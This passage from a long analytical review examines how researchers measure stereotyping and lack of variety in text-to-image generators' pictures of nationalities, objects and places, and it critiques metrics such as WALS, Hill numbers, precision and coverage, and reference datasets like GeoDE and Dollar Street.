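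Many surveys about dress are poorly suited to comparison with generated images because they record opinions about what women should wear, and many women may dress differently. Pew Research Center's *How people in Muslim countries prefer women to dress in public* (2014), for example, describes a University of Michigan survey in seven Muslim-majority countries. Most people there preferred women to cover their hair completely but not necessarily their faces. Turkey and Lebanon were the only countries where more than a quarter considered it appropriate for a woman not to cover her head at all. The Gallup World Poll asked a more useful question in 2010, which was whether women wear a headscarf in public, in 18 countries with large or majority Muslim populations.

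The best available approach for sombreros, and for most other clothes, is to publish the score for several plausible reference values. FLUX.1's sombrero score would then range from 8.6 to 57.6, and readers could see how little weight the lower figure deserves.

### WALS, a measure of variety

A generator could match every reference value and still repeat the same few faces, so *OASIS Uncovers* pairs the stereotype score with the Weighted Alignment Score (WALS), which is meant to measure how much the pictures vary along one attribute.

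The calculation starts with the CLIP embeddings of all pictures of a nationality. A standard technique called singular value decomposition finds the main directions in these embeddings, u₁, u₂ and so on, and the strength of each, σ₁, σ₂ and so on. For an attribute such as a turban, the researchers subtract the embedding of the sentence describing its absence from the embedding of the sentence describing its presence. The result, δA, points from "no turban" to "turban". WALS is the average match between δA and the main directions, weighted by their strength:

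WALS = Σ σᵢ (δA · uᵢ) / Σ σᵢ

Suppose two directions have strengths of 8 and 2. If δA matches the strong one by 0.6 and the weak one by 0.1, WALS is (4.8 + 0.2)/10 = 0.5. If the matches are swapped, WALS is (0.8 + 1.2)/10 = 0.2. A high value is supposed to mean that the attribute accounts for much of the difference between pictures.

By this measure, FLUX.1 varied hats and turbans more than beards and moustaches for all three nationalities, while Stable Diffusion 2 did the reverse. Stable Diffusion 3 reduced some stereotypes, but its images tended to have low variety, so the researchers recommend considering the two measures together.

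The formula has two problems as printed. Singular value decomposition doesn't fix the sign of a direction, so uᵢ and −uᵢ are equally correct but change WALS in opposite ways. Using the absolute value of each match would avoid this. The study also doesn't mention subtracting the average embedding first. Without that step, the strongest direction mostly reflects what all the pictures have in common, and a set in which everyone wears the same turban could get a high score for variety. Until someone repeats the calculation with both corrections, the stereotype scores are better evidence than the WALS values.

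### The link with internet users

The researchers also compared stereotype scores with the number of internet users in each country (881.3 million in India, 96.8 million in Mexico and 78.1 million in Iran). Countries with more users had lower average and maximum scores. The researchers suggest that generators stereotype a nationality more when it has a smaller presence online.

Three countries are far too few to show that the scores depend on internet use. If the two were unrelated, there would still be a one in six chance of this exact order. India, Mexico and Iran also rank in the same order by population. Ranking them by the share of people online reverses the order (roughly 85% for Iran, 75% for Mexico and 60% for India), so the same scores could equally support the conclusion that better internet access makes stereotypes worse.

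The pattern doesn't hold for every model. On the published attributes, FLUX.1 has a slightly higher average for Mexicans (31.8) than for Iranians (30.7). Its maximum is also higher for Mexicans, but that maximum is the doubtful moustache score. A better test would cover dozens of countries and count the captions in the training data that mention each one.

### Who counts as a person from Oceania

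An earlier study, *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (Ghosh and Caliskan, 2023), compared generated pictures with each other instead of with official figures. Ghosh and Caliskan used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate 50 pictures for each of 136 prompts. They compared two prompts by averaging the cosine similarity of CLIP embeddings over all 2,500 pairs of pictures, with one picture from each prompt.

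Pictures of "a person from Oceania" had an average similarity of 0.77 to pictures of Australians and 0.74 to pictures of New Zealanders, but only 0.31 to pictures of Papua New Guineans. Ghosh and Caliskan also rated the similarity of pairs by eye, and their ratings agreed well with the scores. They interpret the result as an erasure of Indigenous peoples, who they say are the majority in Oceania as a whole.

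That claim about the population appears to be wrong. Australia has more than half of Oceania's inhabitants, and about 96% of Australians are not Indigenous. If the pictures of people from Oceania matched census figures, most would look Australian, but about a quarter would look Papua New Guinean. An average similarity can't show whether any did. Counting the 50 pictures by appearance would have answered this.

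In Ghosh and Caliskan's study, software that estimates how sexualised an image is gave average scores of 0.77 for women from Venezuela, 0.39 for women from India and 0.16 for women from the UK. The evidence is strong that Stable Diffusion sexualises Latin American women more than others. Ghosh and Caliskan also include Egyptian women in this group, but the evidence for that is weak because the Egyptian score of 0.28 is lower than the American score of 0.32.

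### Newer comparisons with official figures

Audits from 2026 use better statistics, but these cover the United States or the whole world rather than a range of nationalities. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* covers Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell. Its prompts never mention race but ask for people from particular places, with particular jobs or with particular surnames, for which the US census has racial breakdowns. There are 50 prompts of each type and 100 images per prompt.

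The study measures the distance from the census with total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σ |P − P*|

The sum runs over all racial categories. Because the shares add up to 100%, any excess in one category means an equal shortfall elsewhere, so TVD equals the sum of the stereotype scores of all categories. If a city is 60% white, 30% Black and 10% Asian, and the pictures are 90%, 5% and 5%, TVD is 0.30, which means 30% of the pictures would have to change category to match the city.

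The average TVD was 0.310 for Flux Schnell, 0.312 for Imagen and 0.452 for Stable Diffusion. Imagen scored about the same as Flux Schnell but differed in producing only 172 images that the classifier labelled Black, about 1% of its total. Whenever the census share of Black people was above 5%, Imagen's share was lower. All three generators came much closer to the census figures for surnames closely tied to a national origin, such as Schmidt, Chen and Kim, where TVD was below 0.1.

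Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the people in these images. It agreed fairly well with two human raters overall but poorly on who looks Hispanic, and the raters often disagreed with each other about that too. The results for Black people are therefore more reliable than those for Hispanic people.

Wei and colleagues compared faces from eight open models, four Western and four Chinese, with world population figures. Their prompts named no country. Three of the models depicted more than 80% of people as white, compared with about 11% of the world's population. The 11% is approximate because they had to assign most countries to a single race.

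A further comparison used figures for each model's home market instead of the world. The Western models FLUX and SANA came much closer to the American and European figures than to the world ones. Of the Chinese models, only Hunyuan, with about 90% Asian faces, came close to China's population. Changing the comparison made no such difference for age. In six of the eight models, more than 80% of people were aged 20 to 39, a far larger share than in the world, China, Europe or the United States.

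Matching each attribute separately can also leave out people who combine several of them. In FLUX's images, 36% of people were female and 8.8% were Black, but only 1.9% were Black women or girls under 40. The average for all eight models was 1.3%. Wei and colleagues estimate this group's share of the world population at 5.27% by multiplying the shares of young, female and Black people. The real share is probably higher, because the population of sub-Saharan Africa is younger than the world average.

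*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested two commercial systems with 1,600 images each. Women made up 93.7% of the people in images from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, while men made up 70.6% in those from OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. About 96% of people were white in both. GPT Image 1.5's gender split depended heavily on the prompt's wording, with 99.2% men for "a human being" but 72.5% women for "someone". With a reference value of 50%, the stereotype score for "man" would be 49.2 for the first prompt and 0 for the second.

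These studies show that newer generators still have strong defaults, but not whether their pictures of Iranians or Mexicans have become more accurate. Alsudais covers 206 nationalities but gives no census or survey figures to compare the images with. Someone could add this comparison fairly easily for sex and age, because the United Nations publishes figures on both for almost every country.

### Should the pictures match a census?

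A reference value describes a population but does not establish what a generator ought to show. In an example using text, Zheng, He and colleagues (*Who Should Be Generated?*, 2026) asked six language models to invent "a CEO in the United States" 30 times each, and between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Women make up 33.0% of US chief executives and 49.8% of US residents. The models exceeded both figures, but a model with 45% women would show too many compared with chief executives and too few compared with residents.

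The case for *matching the population* is that every resident should count equally. No single picture of an invented person is wrong, but leaving a group out of thousands of pictures treats it as if it didn't belong to the country. Matching also doesn't depend on how the categories are drawn. Suppose a generator divided pictures of Indians equally between Hindus, Muslims and everyone else. Splitting "everyone else" into Christians, Sikhs and others would raise that 6% of the population from a third of the pictures to three fifths. If the pictures matched the population, these groups would make up 6% of them with or without the split.

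Even people who accept this argument disagree about which population to match. *OASIS Uncovers* would compare pictures of doctors with actual doctors. Zheng and colleagues prefer a comparison with the country's residents, because employment figures partly reflect discrimination and unequal access to education, but they make an exception when the user wants to simulate a workforce. The proxy study does not treat census accuracy as the goal. It notes that only 5% of US lawyers are Black, and asks whether pictures should repeat this or show a more equal future. It also warns that a US public body could face constitutional problems if it required companies to meet demographic targets.

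The choice of baseline has a large effect on the results. Zheng and colleagues compared 51,840 texts first with resident populations and then with an equal split between categories. On a scale from 0 to 1, the switch changed the scores for individual combinations of prompt and attribute by about 0.3 on average, while the overall scores of the six models differed by only 0.1.

The case for *showing the full range* is that users often see only one picture or a handful. If 2% of Indians wear turbans, a generator that matches this rate has only an 8% chance of including one in a set of four. Almost every user would see only people without turbans, even if the proportion across millions of pictures was correct. Someone making a school worksheet about India may be better served by four people who differ in age, religion and dress.

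This approach needs rules about which groups to include and how often. Zheng and colleagues note that a minimum share for small groups is incomplete as a target until someone specifies the groups, the minimum and whose share will shrink. For common attributes, though, range and accuracy are compatible. A generator could put two women and two men in every set of four, which would be both varied and close to the population. Range and accuracy conflict mainly for groups too small to appear in every set.

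The case for *showing what the user wants to recognise* is that someone who asks for "a Mexican person" has chosen to mention the nationality and may want it to be visible. If people wear jeans equally often in Mexico and elsewhere, jeans don't help viewers recognise the nationality. If 1% of Mexicans and 0.01% of other people wear sombreros, a sombrero multiplies the odds that the person is Mexican by 100. The features that make a picture recognisable are therefore often rare. Using them may suit a festival poster, for example, but the generator will get a high stereotype score for doing what the user wanted.

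Some users name a country only to set the scene, though none of these studies measured how many do. A street sign, a bus or a shopfront can identify a country without suggesting anything about how its people dress. Users can ask for a sombrero if they want one, but they may not realise that they have to ask for a Mexican in ordinary clothes.

The argument that stereotypes help users recognise a country is also much weaker for sex and age than for clothes. A picture of a young woman in Tehran can be just as recognisably Iranian as one of an old man. The 99.8% share of men in Stable Diffusion 3's images of Iran doesn't match the population or show its range, and users don't need it to recognise the country.

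## Generated images compared with photographs and with one another

A generator's images can match a country's average without matching its range of variation. Suppose someone rates how wealthy 100 houses look, on a scale from 1 to 5, in photographs of a country and in images from two generators.

| Houses with each rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Standard deviation | Hill number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
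| Photographs | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 3 | 1.41 | 5 |
| Generator A | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Generator B | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The ratings in all three sets average 3. Generator A produces the same middling house every time, and generator B produces only shacks and mansions. B looks more varied than the real country when measured by standard deviation, because standard deviation measures how far apart the ratings are rather than how many different ratings occur. The Hill number, which ecologists use to express the effective number of species in a forest, measures how many different ratings effectively occur.

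The Hill number is e raised to the power of the entropy H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of each kind. For generator B, H is ln 2, so the Hill number is 2. Unlike WALS, which depends on CLIP embeddings, the Hill number requires only a count of how often each answer occurs.

### Ten objects in 16 countries

*GeoDiv* applies Hill numbers to 160,000 pictures. The researchers generated 250 pictures for each combination of model, country and object. They used four models (Stable Diffusion 2.1, 3 and 3.5, and FLUX.1), 16 countries and ten objects (backyards, bags, cars, chairs, cooking pots, dogs, houses, plates of food, shopfronts and stoves). The prompts had the form "a photo of a car in Nigeria", without words such as "typical".

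Their visual diversity index has one part for the object and one for the background. Five language models proposed questions about each object, such as whether a house has a flat or sloped roof, and a sixth merged the lists. Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered the questions for each picture. It could choose several answers or "none of the above", and the researchers left a picture out of any question about a feature it didn't show. Since some questions have more possible answers than others, they rescaled the Hill number:

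score = (exp(H) − 1) / (K − 1)

K is the number of possible answers. The score is 0 when every picture gets the same answer and 1 when all answers are equally common.

One background question is about the road or terrain and has four possible answers: a paved road, a dirt or gravel road, natural ground, or a tiled surface. Across the four models, 77% of the pictures of Nigerian cars show a dirt or gravel road. If the other 23% divide evenly among the remaining answers, H is about 0.79, the Hill number is 2.21, and the score is (2.21 − 1)/3, or 0.40. For American cars, 85% of the pictures show a paved road, and the same calculation gives a score of 0.27.

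By this measure, the Nigerian pictures are more varied. The score would be the same if 77% of the Nigerian cars were on paved roads, because it doesn't depend on which answer is most common. Finding a stereotype therefore requires looking at the percentage for each answer. Egypt has the highest overall score of the 16 countries, yet 99% of Stable Diffusion 3.5's Egyptian houses are stone, so the question about house materials, which has six possible answers, scores only about 0.01.

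In the same model's images, 88% of British houses are brick, and stoves have several burners in the United Kingdom and the United States but only one in India, Nigeria and Egypt. FLUX.1 usually generates brown bags, but its bags for China tend to be red. Across all models, dense buildings appear behind 57% of the objects generated for India and 17% of those for the United Arab Emirates. Other patterns hold everywhere. For example, nearly all chairs have backrests.

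### Affluence and maintenance

Gemini also rated each picture from 1 to 5 for affluence, which covers the whole scene, and for maintenance, which covers only the physical condition of the object.

| Pictures | Average affluence | Average maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| India, Nigeria and Colombia, all models | 2.31 | 3.34 |
| Japan, UAE and UK, all models | 3.53 | 4.30 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, all countries | 2.41 | 3.23 |
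| FLUX.1, all countries | 3.82 | 4.73 |

How affluent the houses look depends more on the model than on whether the country is among the three poorest-looking or the three richest-looking. Nigerian houses average 1.74 for affluence in Stable Diffusion 2.1, 2.18 in Stable Diffusion 3 and 4.15 in FLUX.1. FLUX.1 draws much the same large suburban house, with a porch and a neat lawn, for Nigeria, India, Britain and the United States. Someone who checked only for images of poverty would miss this uniformity and wrongly conclude that FLUX.1 had solved the problem of stereotyping.

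A low rating for India or Nigeria isn't necessarily an exaggeration, since both countries are much poorer than Japan. The researchers avoid this question by treating the full range of conditions as the ideal for every country. To get closer to that ideal for India, they wrote prompts that named a level of affluence and generated more pictures at the levels that had been rare. Three models' affluence scores, based on ratings by people from India, rose from 0.52–0.62 to 0.87–0.94. The models can evidently depict more of India than they do by default. However, an equal number of pictures at each level doesn't match the distribution of wealth in India, or probably in any other country.

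The two scales also overlap. The description of the lowest affluence grade includes dirt and broken infrastructure, so a dirt road lowers a picture's affluence rating. Nigeria's low ratings and its unpaved roads are therefore partly the same finding. Dust can lower the maintenance rating too, as with one Egyptian luxury sports car that scored 5 for affluence but 2 for maintenance because its bonnet was dusty.

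### How well Gemini's answers match people's

Gemini's answers about objects and backgrounds matched the majority answer of three human annotators for 86% of 240 picture–question pairs. The researchers also recruited three residents in each of 14 countries to rate 40 pictures of their own country. The rank correlation between their ratings and Gemini's averaged 0.76 for affluence and 0.69 for maintenance. Affluence correlations ranged from 0.62 in Egypt to 0.90 in Mexico, and the lowest maintenance correlation was 0.37 in the United Kingdom. The researchers found no participants in Nigeria or Turkey, so residents did not check the ratings of Nigeria, one of the three poorest-looking countries.

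A bigger limitation is that these are correlations within each country. If Gemini rated every Indian picture one point too low, India's correlation would still be 0.89. The test shows that Gemini can tell richer scenes from poorer ones in India, but not that it applies the same standard to India and Japan. Comparing average ratings by residents wouldn't fully solve this, because people in Mumbai and Tokyo may have different ideas of moderate affluence. Asking one mixed group to rate pictures of all the countries would be a better test.

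The diversity scores stabilise at about 100 to 150 pictures per combination of object and country, far more than the 15 or so per scene and country in DALLE Street. They also depend on the prompt's wording. When the researchers changed "in" to "located in" and dropped "a photo of", the new scores for FLUX.1 correlated at only 0.45 with the originals. Most countries' overall scores lie between 0.36 and 0.41, so their exact order matters little, although India is clearly last at 0.34.

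### The same questions for real photographs

The researchers also analysed photographs from GeoDE, a collection of 61,940 images of 40 kinds of everyday object. Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues paid more than 4,500 people in six world regions to take the photographs (*GeoDE*, 2023).

| Variety score | GeoDE photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance of the object | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Background | 0.42 | 0.31 |
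| Maintenance | 0.61 | 0.34 |

For affluence, the photographs were only slightly more varied than the generated pictures. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because GeoDE has no photographs from India or the United States, which both have low scores among the generated pictures. But leaving out these two countries would only raise the generated pictures' average overall score from 0.387 to 0.392. GeoDE's sets are also often small, with 12 houses from China, for example. Small samples tend to miss rare answers and make a collection look less varied than it is, so the real gap may be larger than the table shows.

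A generator should match the variety that actually exists in a country, so more variety isn't always better. For the appearance of cars in Indonesia, all three generators produce more variety than the photographs show. The photographs score 0.49, FLUX.1 scores 0.54, Stable Diffusion 3 scores 0.71 and Stable Diffusion 2.1 scores 0.85. Most of the photographed cars are ordinary mid-range ones, while Stable Diffusion 2.1 adds vintage and decaying cars.

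The clearest difference is in where the objects are. The next table shows the percentage of pictures set indoors.

| Object | GeoDE | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 3 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag | 96 | 4 | 10 | 13 | 35 |
| Chair | 88 | 1 | 11 | 12 | 84 |
| Cooking pot | 96 | 1 | 27 | 11 | 57 |
| Stove | 93 | 16 | 67 | 58 | 88 |

People photographed their bags and cooking pots at home, but most of the generated images show these objects outdoors. Naming a country in the prompt may cause this, because outdoor scenes have room for streets and landscapes that viewers associate with the country. Running the same prompts without a country would test this explanation.

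Gemini also rated how strongly each picture reflected local culture, from 1 for a globalised look to 5 for one rooted in tradition. GeoDE's photographs averaged 1.87, compared with 2.66 for FLUX.1, 2.79 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.28 for Stable Diffusion 2.1. This fits the idea that generators exaggerate national character, but the evidence is weaker than for the other ratings. Gemini's agreement with residents was only 0.41, and the researchers limited the comparison to six countries where agreement was higher. One of the six is India, for which GeoDE has no photographs. The photographers were also told to fill at least a quarter of the frame with the object and to avoid people, which leaves less room for signs of local culture.

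### When different things are nearly the same

A Hill number treats any two kinds as completely different, so five baroque churches would count as no less varied than a church, a tram, a market, a park and a tower block. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (Liu, Janowicz and Karimi, 2026) used the Leinster–Cobbold number, a version that takes similarity into account.

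Both numbers come in different orders, and a higher order gives common kinds more weight. For a forest with 900 trees of one species and 100 of another, the plain Hill number is 2 at order 0, which simply counts the species. It is 1.38 at order 1, the version based on entropy, and 1.22 at order 2. At order 2, the similarity-weighted number is

D = 1 / Σ pᵢ pⱼ zᵢⱼ

The sum is over all pairs of kinds i and j, including each kind paired with itself, and zᵢⱼ is the similarity between i and j, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical).

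Liu and colleagues applied this to landmarks in pictures of Vienna. They calculated the similarity of two landmarks as 1/(1 + steps), where steps is the number of steps between them in Wikidata, a public database of linked facts. St. Stephen's Cathedral and the Karlskirche, both churches, are three steps apart, so their similarity is 0.25. The State Opera is four steps from each, so its similarity to each is 0.20. If a generator showed these three landmarks equally often, the plain number would be 3 and the weighted number would be 9/(3 + 2 × 0.65), or about 2.1.

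Researchers gave the prompt "Generate an image of Vienna" 30 times to each of five OpenAI image models, and also to the language model GPT-4o working with an image model, and recorded the main landmark in each picture. St. Stephen's Cathedral was the most common landmark for every model. GPT Image 1 showed it in 97% of its pictures and the Karlskirche in the rest, which made it the least varied model on both measures of variety. One picture from GPT-4o's system combined the cathedral and the State Opera in a view that doesn't exist in Vienna. The landmarks named first in revised prompts were more varied than those in the pictures, but this alone doesn't show whether prompt revision adds or removes variety.

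DALL-E 2, the oldest model, had the most even mix of landmarks at orders above about 1 on the measure that ignores similarity. When similarity was counted, GPT Image 1.5, the newest model at the time, ranked first at orders above about 1.5. With 30 pictures per model, these rankings are uncertain. DALL-E 2's result relies on even fewer pictures, because a third of its images had no recognisable landmark. The study classes such images as invalid, so a good picture of an ordinary Viennese street would not count towards variety.

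The weighted numbers are all below 3.5, while the plain ones go up to 6. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models are considerably less varied than the plain number indicates. But much of this drop comes from their similarity scale. No two landmarks in the study are more than four steps apart, so even the least related pair counts as 20% alike. Six landmarks with only that minimum similarity, shown equally often, would get a weighted number of 3, and adding more such landmarks could never raise it above 5. The weighted measure is still useful for ranking models, but we can learn little about them by comparing its size with that of the plain one.

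*GeoDiv* also found more variety in older models, with average scores of 0.43 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 0.37 for version 3, 0.35 for version 3.5 and 0.32 for FLUX.1. Newer models don't always produce less varied images, as GPT Image 1.5 shows. Neither study covers GPT Image 2 or its successors, so it's unclear how varied the images from OpenAI's current models are compared with those from the models tested.

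### Distance from the default image

Another approach compares the pictures for each country with default pictures, generated from prompts without a country. In *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, Naik and Nushi (2023) used DALL-E 2 and an early version of Stable Diffusion to generate 250 pictures of each of many everyday situations, both without a country and for each of 12 countries. They averaged the CLIP embeddings of each set and measured the distance between each country's average and the default average. They wrote "in Ethiopia" instead of "Ethiopian" in the prompts because nationality adjectives filled the pictures with flags.

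These are some of their distances for DALL-E 2:

| Situation | Nigeria | Ethiopia | India | Mexico | Germany | USA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Classroom | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Plaza | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Bar | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The default wedding is close to an American or German one. Across all situations, Nigeria, Ethiopia and Papua New Guinea were most often the furthest from the default. The default plaza is an exception, as it is closest to a Mexican one and as far from an American one as from a Nigerian one.

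None of these distances involves a real photograph. The distance of 0.18 for Nigerian weddings could mean that DALL-E 2 accurately depicts weddings that look different from the default, or that it depicts a stereotype. Small distances are also ambiguous. Shopping malls in early Stable Diffusion all have distances of 0.04 or less, perhaps because malls look alike around the world or because the country's name had little effect on the images.

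Comparing averages is also misleading when the default pictures are a mixture. Suppose pictures of three countries lie at 0, 5 and 10 on some visual scale, and the default set contains equal numbers of all three. Its average is 5, so it seems to match the middle country perfectly and leave out the other two. Matching each default picture to its nearest country, as Bianchi and colleagues did with continents, would reveal the even split.

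That method needs a reliable way to match pictures, however. In an experiment with ten cultural clusters of three countries each, researchers trained two image classifiers on pictures from prompts that named a country, then used them to sort pictures from prompts that didn't. One classifier assigned 14% of DALL-E 2's default pictures to the Nordic cluster and the other assigned 25%. The same researchers used the similarity of embeddings to measure variety, and found the most variety for the United States in all three models they tested, including Stable Diffusion 2.1. *GeoDiv*, which uses specific questions about everyday objects, places the United States among the least varied of its 16 countries. The difference may come from the measure or from the subjects, since the cluster experiment included festivals, performances and mythical figures.

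### Realism and coverage in 2023

In *DIG In* (2023), an early large comparison of generated images with photographs, Hall, Ross and colleagues tested five now outdated models, including two versions of the open model behind Stable Diffusion. They used photographs from GeoDE and Dollar Street, and their prompts named an object alone, an object in a world region, or an object in a country.

The method uses an image-recognition network called Inception to compute an embedding of every image. It then draws a sphere around each photograph's embedding, with a radius equal to the distance to one of its nearest neighbours among the other photographs. *Precision*, the measure of realism, is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one sphere. *Coverage*, the measure of variety, is the share of spheres that contain at least one generated image.

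In a simple example, one number describes each image. Five photographs lie at 0, 1, 2, 10 and 11, each at the centre of a sphere with a radius of 1. If a generator produces five pictures that all lie at 1.2, every picture falls inside a sphere, so precision is 100%. Only the spheres around 1 and 2 contain a generated picture, so coverage is 40%. The pictures are realistic, but they miss most of what the photographs show.

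Measured against GeoDE photographs, images generated from prompts naming Africa, West Asia or East Asia had lower precision and coverage than those from prompts naming Europe or the Americas. Generated cars in Africa were almost all boxy SUVs in rural or desert settings, which were rare in the photographs. The models also tended to place dogs and bags outdoors, as the newer models did. Naming a country instead of a region increased coverage for four of the five models, so "a car in Nigeria" may well produce more variety than "a car in Africa".

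Hall and colleagues also used CLIP to score how recognisable the requested object was. Adding a region to the prompt lowered this score for all five models. Many of the lowest-scoring pictures of bags in particular countries showed the country's flag.

The older open model had higher precision and coverage than its successor. Hall and colleagues suggest that extra training on attractive images made the newer version's output less like ordinary photographs. They didn't test this, but it would also be consistent with the identical tidy suburbs that FLUX.1 generates.

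Hall and colleagues found that adding "in Africa" to the prompt made the generated images less like GeoDE's African photographs but more like Dollar Street's. They attribute this difference to Dollar Street's focus on poorer, rarely photographed places and to its more visible backgrounds. The same stereotyped images can therefore seem more or less realistic depending on which photographs of Africa they are compared with.

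### What the photograph collections contain

Dollar Street began as a website showing how families live at different incomes. Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues (2022) released 38,479 labelled images from it in *The Dollar Street Dataset*. The households' monthly incomes range from about $27 to $19,671, adjusted for local prices, according to *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2023). These figures are estimates based on the income and consumption that families reported.

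The number of images per country ranges from 45 for Canada to 4,704 for India, with a median of 407. *Predicting Economic Welfare with Images on Wealth* (2022) counts 44,581 photographs of 430 families in 66 countries on the website, or about 104 per family. At that rate, a typical country's 407 images would come from about four homes, and Canada's 45 might all come from one. If one of four homes has a dirt floor, the country's share of dirt floors is 25%, however many photographs show that floor.

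Pooling the images also gives some countries far more weight than others. *Digital Divides in Scene Recognition* (2024), which tested how well software recognises rooms, avoided this by randomly sampling at most ten images per country. This makes continental averages fairer but doesn't increase the number of homes.

Dollar Street's photographs are also hard to compare with generated images because its labels often describe what an object is for. The "bed" category, for example, can include a straw mat. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) uses this example to explain why its researchers relabelled the collection. A generator asked for "a bed" will probably produce a bed frame with a mattress, so the comparison would partly measure a difference in what "bed" means.

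GeoDE has many more contributors, but they are mostly from 19 countries, and all took photographs for pay through the company Appen. They needed a suitable phone, so the poorest households are probably under-represented. The instructions asked for good lighting and no people, which makes GeoDE unsuitable as a standard for crowd sizes. By design, it has similar numbers of images for each region and object, so the number of boats or bicycles in it doesn't show how common they are.

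Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish GeoDE's photographs from Dollar Street's, and it was right 96.1% of the time, partly because the two collections contain different objects. Since a classifier can distinguish real photographs from different sources, its ability to distinguish generated images from GeoDE photographs doesn't necessarily mean the generated images are unrealistic.

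Dollar Street's income data make a partial correction possible. Suppose 60% of a country's photographed homes are poor, compared with 30% of its actual homes, and that 80% of poor homes and 10% of the others have dirt floors. Dirt floors then appear in 52% of the photographed homes, but weighting the homes by the true income shares gives 31%. A generator that put dirt floors in half its pictures would look accurate next to the raw collection, although it would overstate them by 19 percentage points. This correction needs enough homes in each income group, which most of Dollar Street's countries lack. For floors and walls, the housing questions in a census or household survey are a better source, and they could also show how many Egyptian houses are made of stone.

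## How people respond to images of their own and other countries

Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023), in *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, asked 540 people in 27 countries to rate how well generated pictures reflected their own surroundings, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (to a great extent). Each person rated 80 pictures, half from DALL-E 2 and half from Stable Diffusion. The pictures showed ten common things: a beach, city, dress, festival, flag, house, kitchen, park, road and wedding. Half of the prompts named the person's country and half named no country.

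| Raters' country | Country not named | Country named | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.35 | 3.54 | 0.19 |
| India | 3.24 | 3.74 | 0.50 |
| Canada | 2.82 | 3.62 | 0.80 |
| Mexico | 2.59 | 3.83 | 1.24 |
| Germany | 2.26 | 3.64 | 1.38 |
| Japan | 1.95 | 3.55 | 1.60 |
| Greece | 1.94 | 3.43 | 1.49 |
| Average of all 27 | 2.39 | 3.49 | 1.10 |

The default pictures best matched the United States and India, the only countries with average scores above 3. Naming the country raised scores for every country, by an average of 1.44 points for DALL-E 2 and 0.75 for Stable Diffusion. With the country named, the United States ranked only twelfth.

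People in different countries may use a five-point scale differently, so it is safer to compare the gains than the scores. For example, strict raters alone can't explain Japan's average of 1.95, because the same people gave an average of 3.55 when the prompt named Japan.

Some of the gain may have other causes. Only the prompts that named a country included the word "typical", as in a typical house or wedding. The pictures also looked more realistic when the prompt named a country (for DALL-E 2, 4.14 compared with 3.73), and participants said realism moderately influenced their ratings.

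### Flags and the American lead

One of the ten items, the flag, has a right answer. According to Rest of World, Stable Diffusion produces an American flag when asked for "a flag". If both generators always did this, Americans would rate the flags 5 and everyone else would rate them 1. That 4-point difference on one of ten items would account for 0.4 of the 1.0-point gap between the United States and the average of the other 26 countries.

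Flags can't explain the whole gap, however. DALL-E 2's default houses scored 3.95 among Americans and Canadians and 2.09 among everyone else.

The order of the top two countries is uncertain. The margins are ±0.18 for the United States and ±0.41 for India, and India came first when DALL-E 2 is considered alone. Indian participants also said realism influenced their ratings more than participants from other countries did (4.16 out of 5), so some of them may have given higher ratings for picture quality.

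Basu and colleagues found that scores for the default pictures rose with a country's population (a correlation of 0.64) but were unrelated to income per person. The correlation with population falls to about 0.4 without the two most populous countries in the study, which also had the two highest scores.

The researchers also tested whether CLIP could replace the raters. CLIP's choice of the more representative of two pictures matched people's choice 52.4% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

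### Generated clothes beside real ones

In *Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens*, Bayramli, Suleymanzade and colleagues (2025) listed 50 landmarks, 50 garments and 50 dishes for each of ten countries and generated pictures of them with Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1. Three people from each country then compared a generated picture of an item with three real photographs of it and rated the similarity from 1 to 5.

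For clothing, one question was only about colour and texture. The table shows how the countries ranked on it, with 1 as the best.

| Country | Stable Diffusion XL | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Mexico | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Indonesia | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Pakistan | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Azerbaijan | 7 | 7 | 7 |
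| Spain | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Ethiopia | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| China | 10 | 8 | 9 |

Bayramli and colleagues conclude that the generators do better for countries with a large online presence. Ethiopia's low ranking fits that conclusion, but Spain and China are also in the bottom three for every generator, below Indonesia and Pakistan. Strict rating probably doesn't explain Spain's low ranking, because the Spanish raters' scores put their country second for the presentation of food with all three generators.

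The clothing question can't show whether generators exaggerate a country's colours. Each prompt named a garment, such as a hanfu from China, and raters compared the generated garment with photographs of the same garment. A generator could draw every hanfu accurately and still show far too many people wearing hanfu. The question also combined colour with texture, so a low rating could mean that the colour was right but the texture was wrong.

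Agreement between the three raters was low. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.07 in the United States to 0.17 in South Korea. Kappa understates agreement on rating scales because it counts a 4 and a 5 as the same amount of disagreement as a 1 and a 5. Even so, differences of one or two places in these rankings mean little.

### Known stereotypes in portraits of 135 groups

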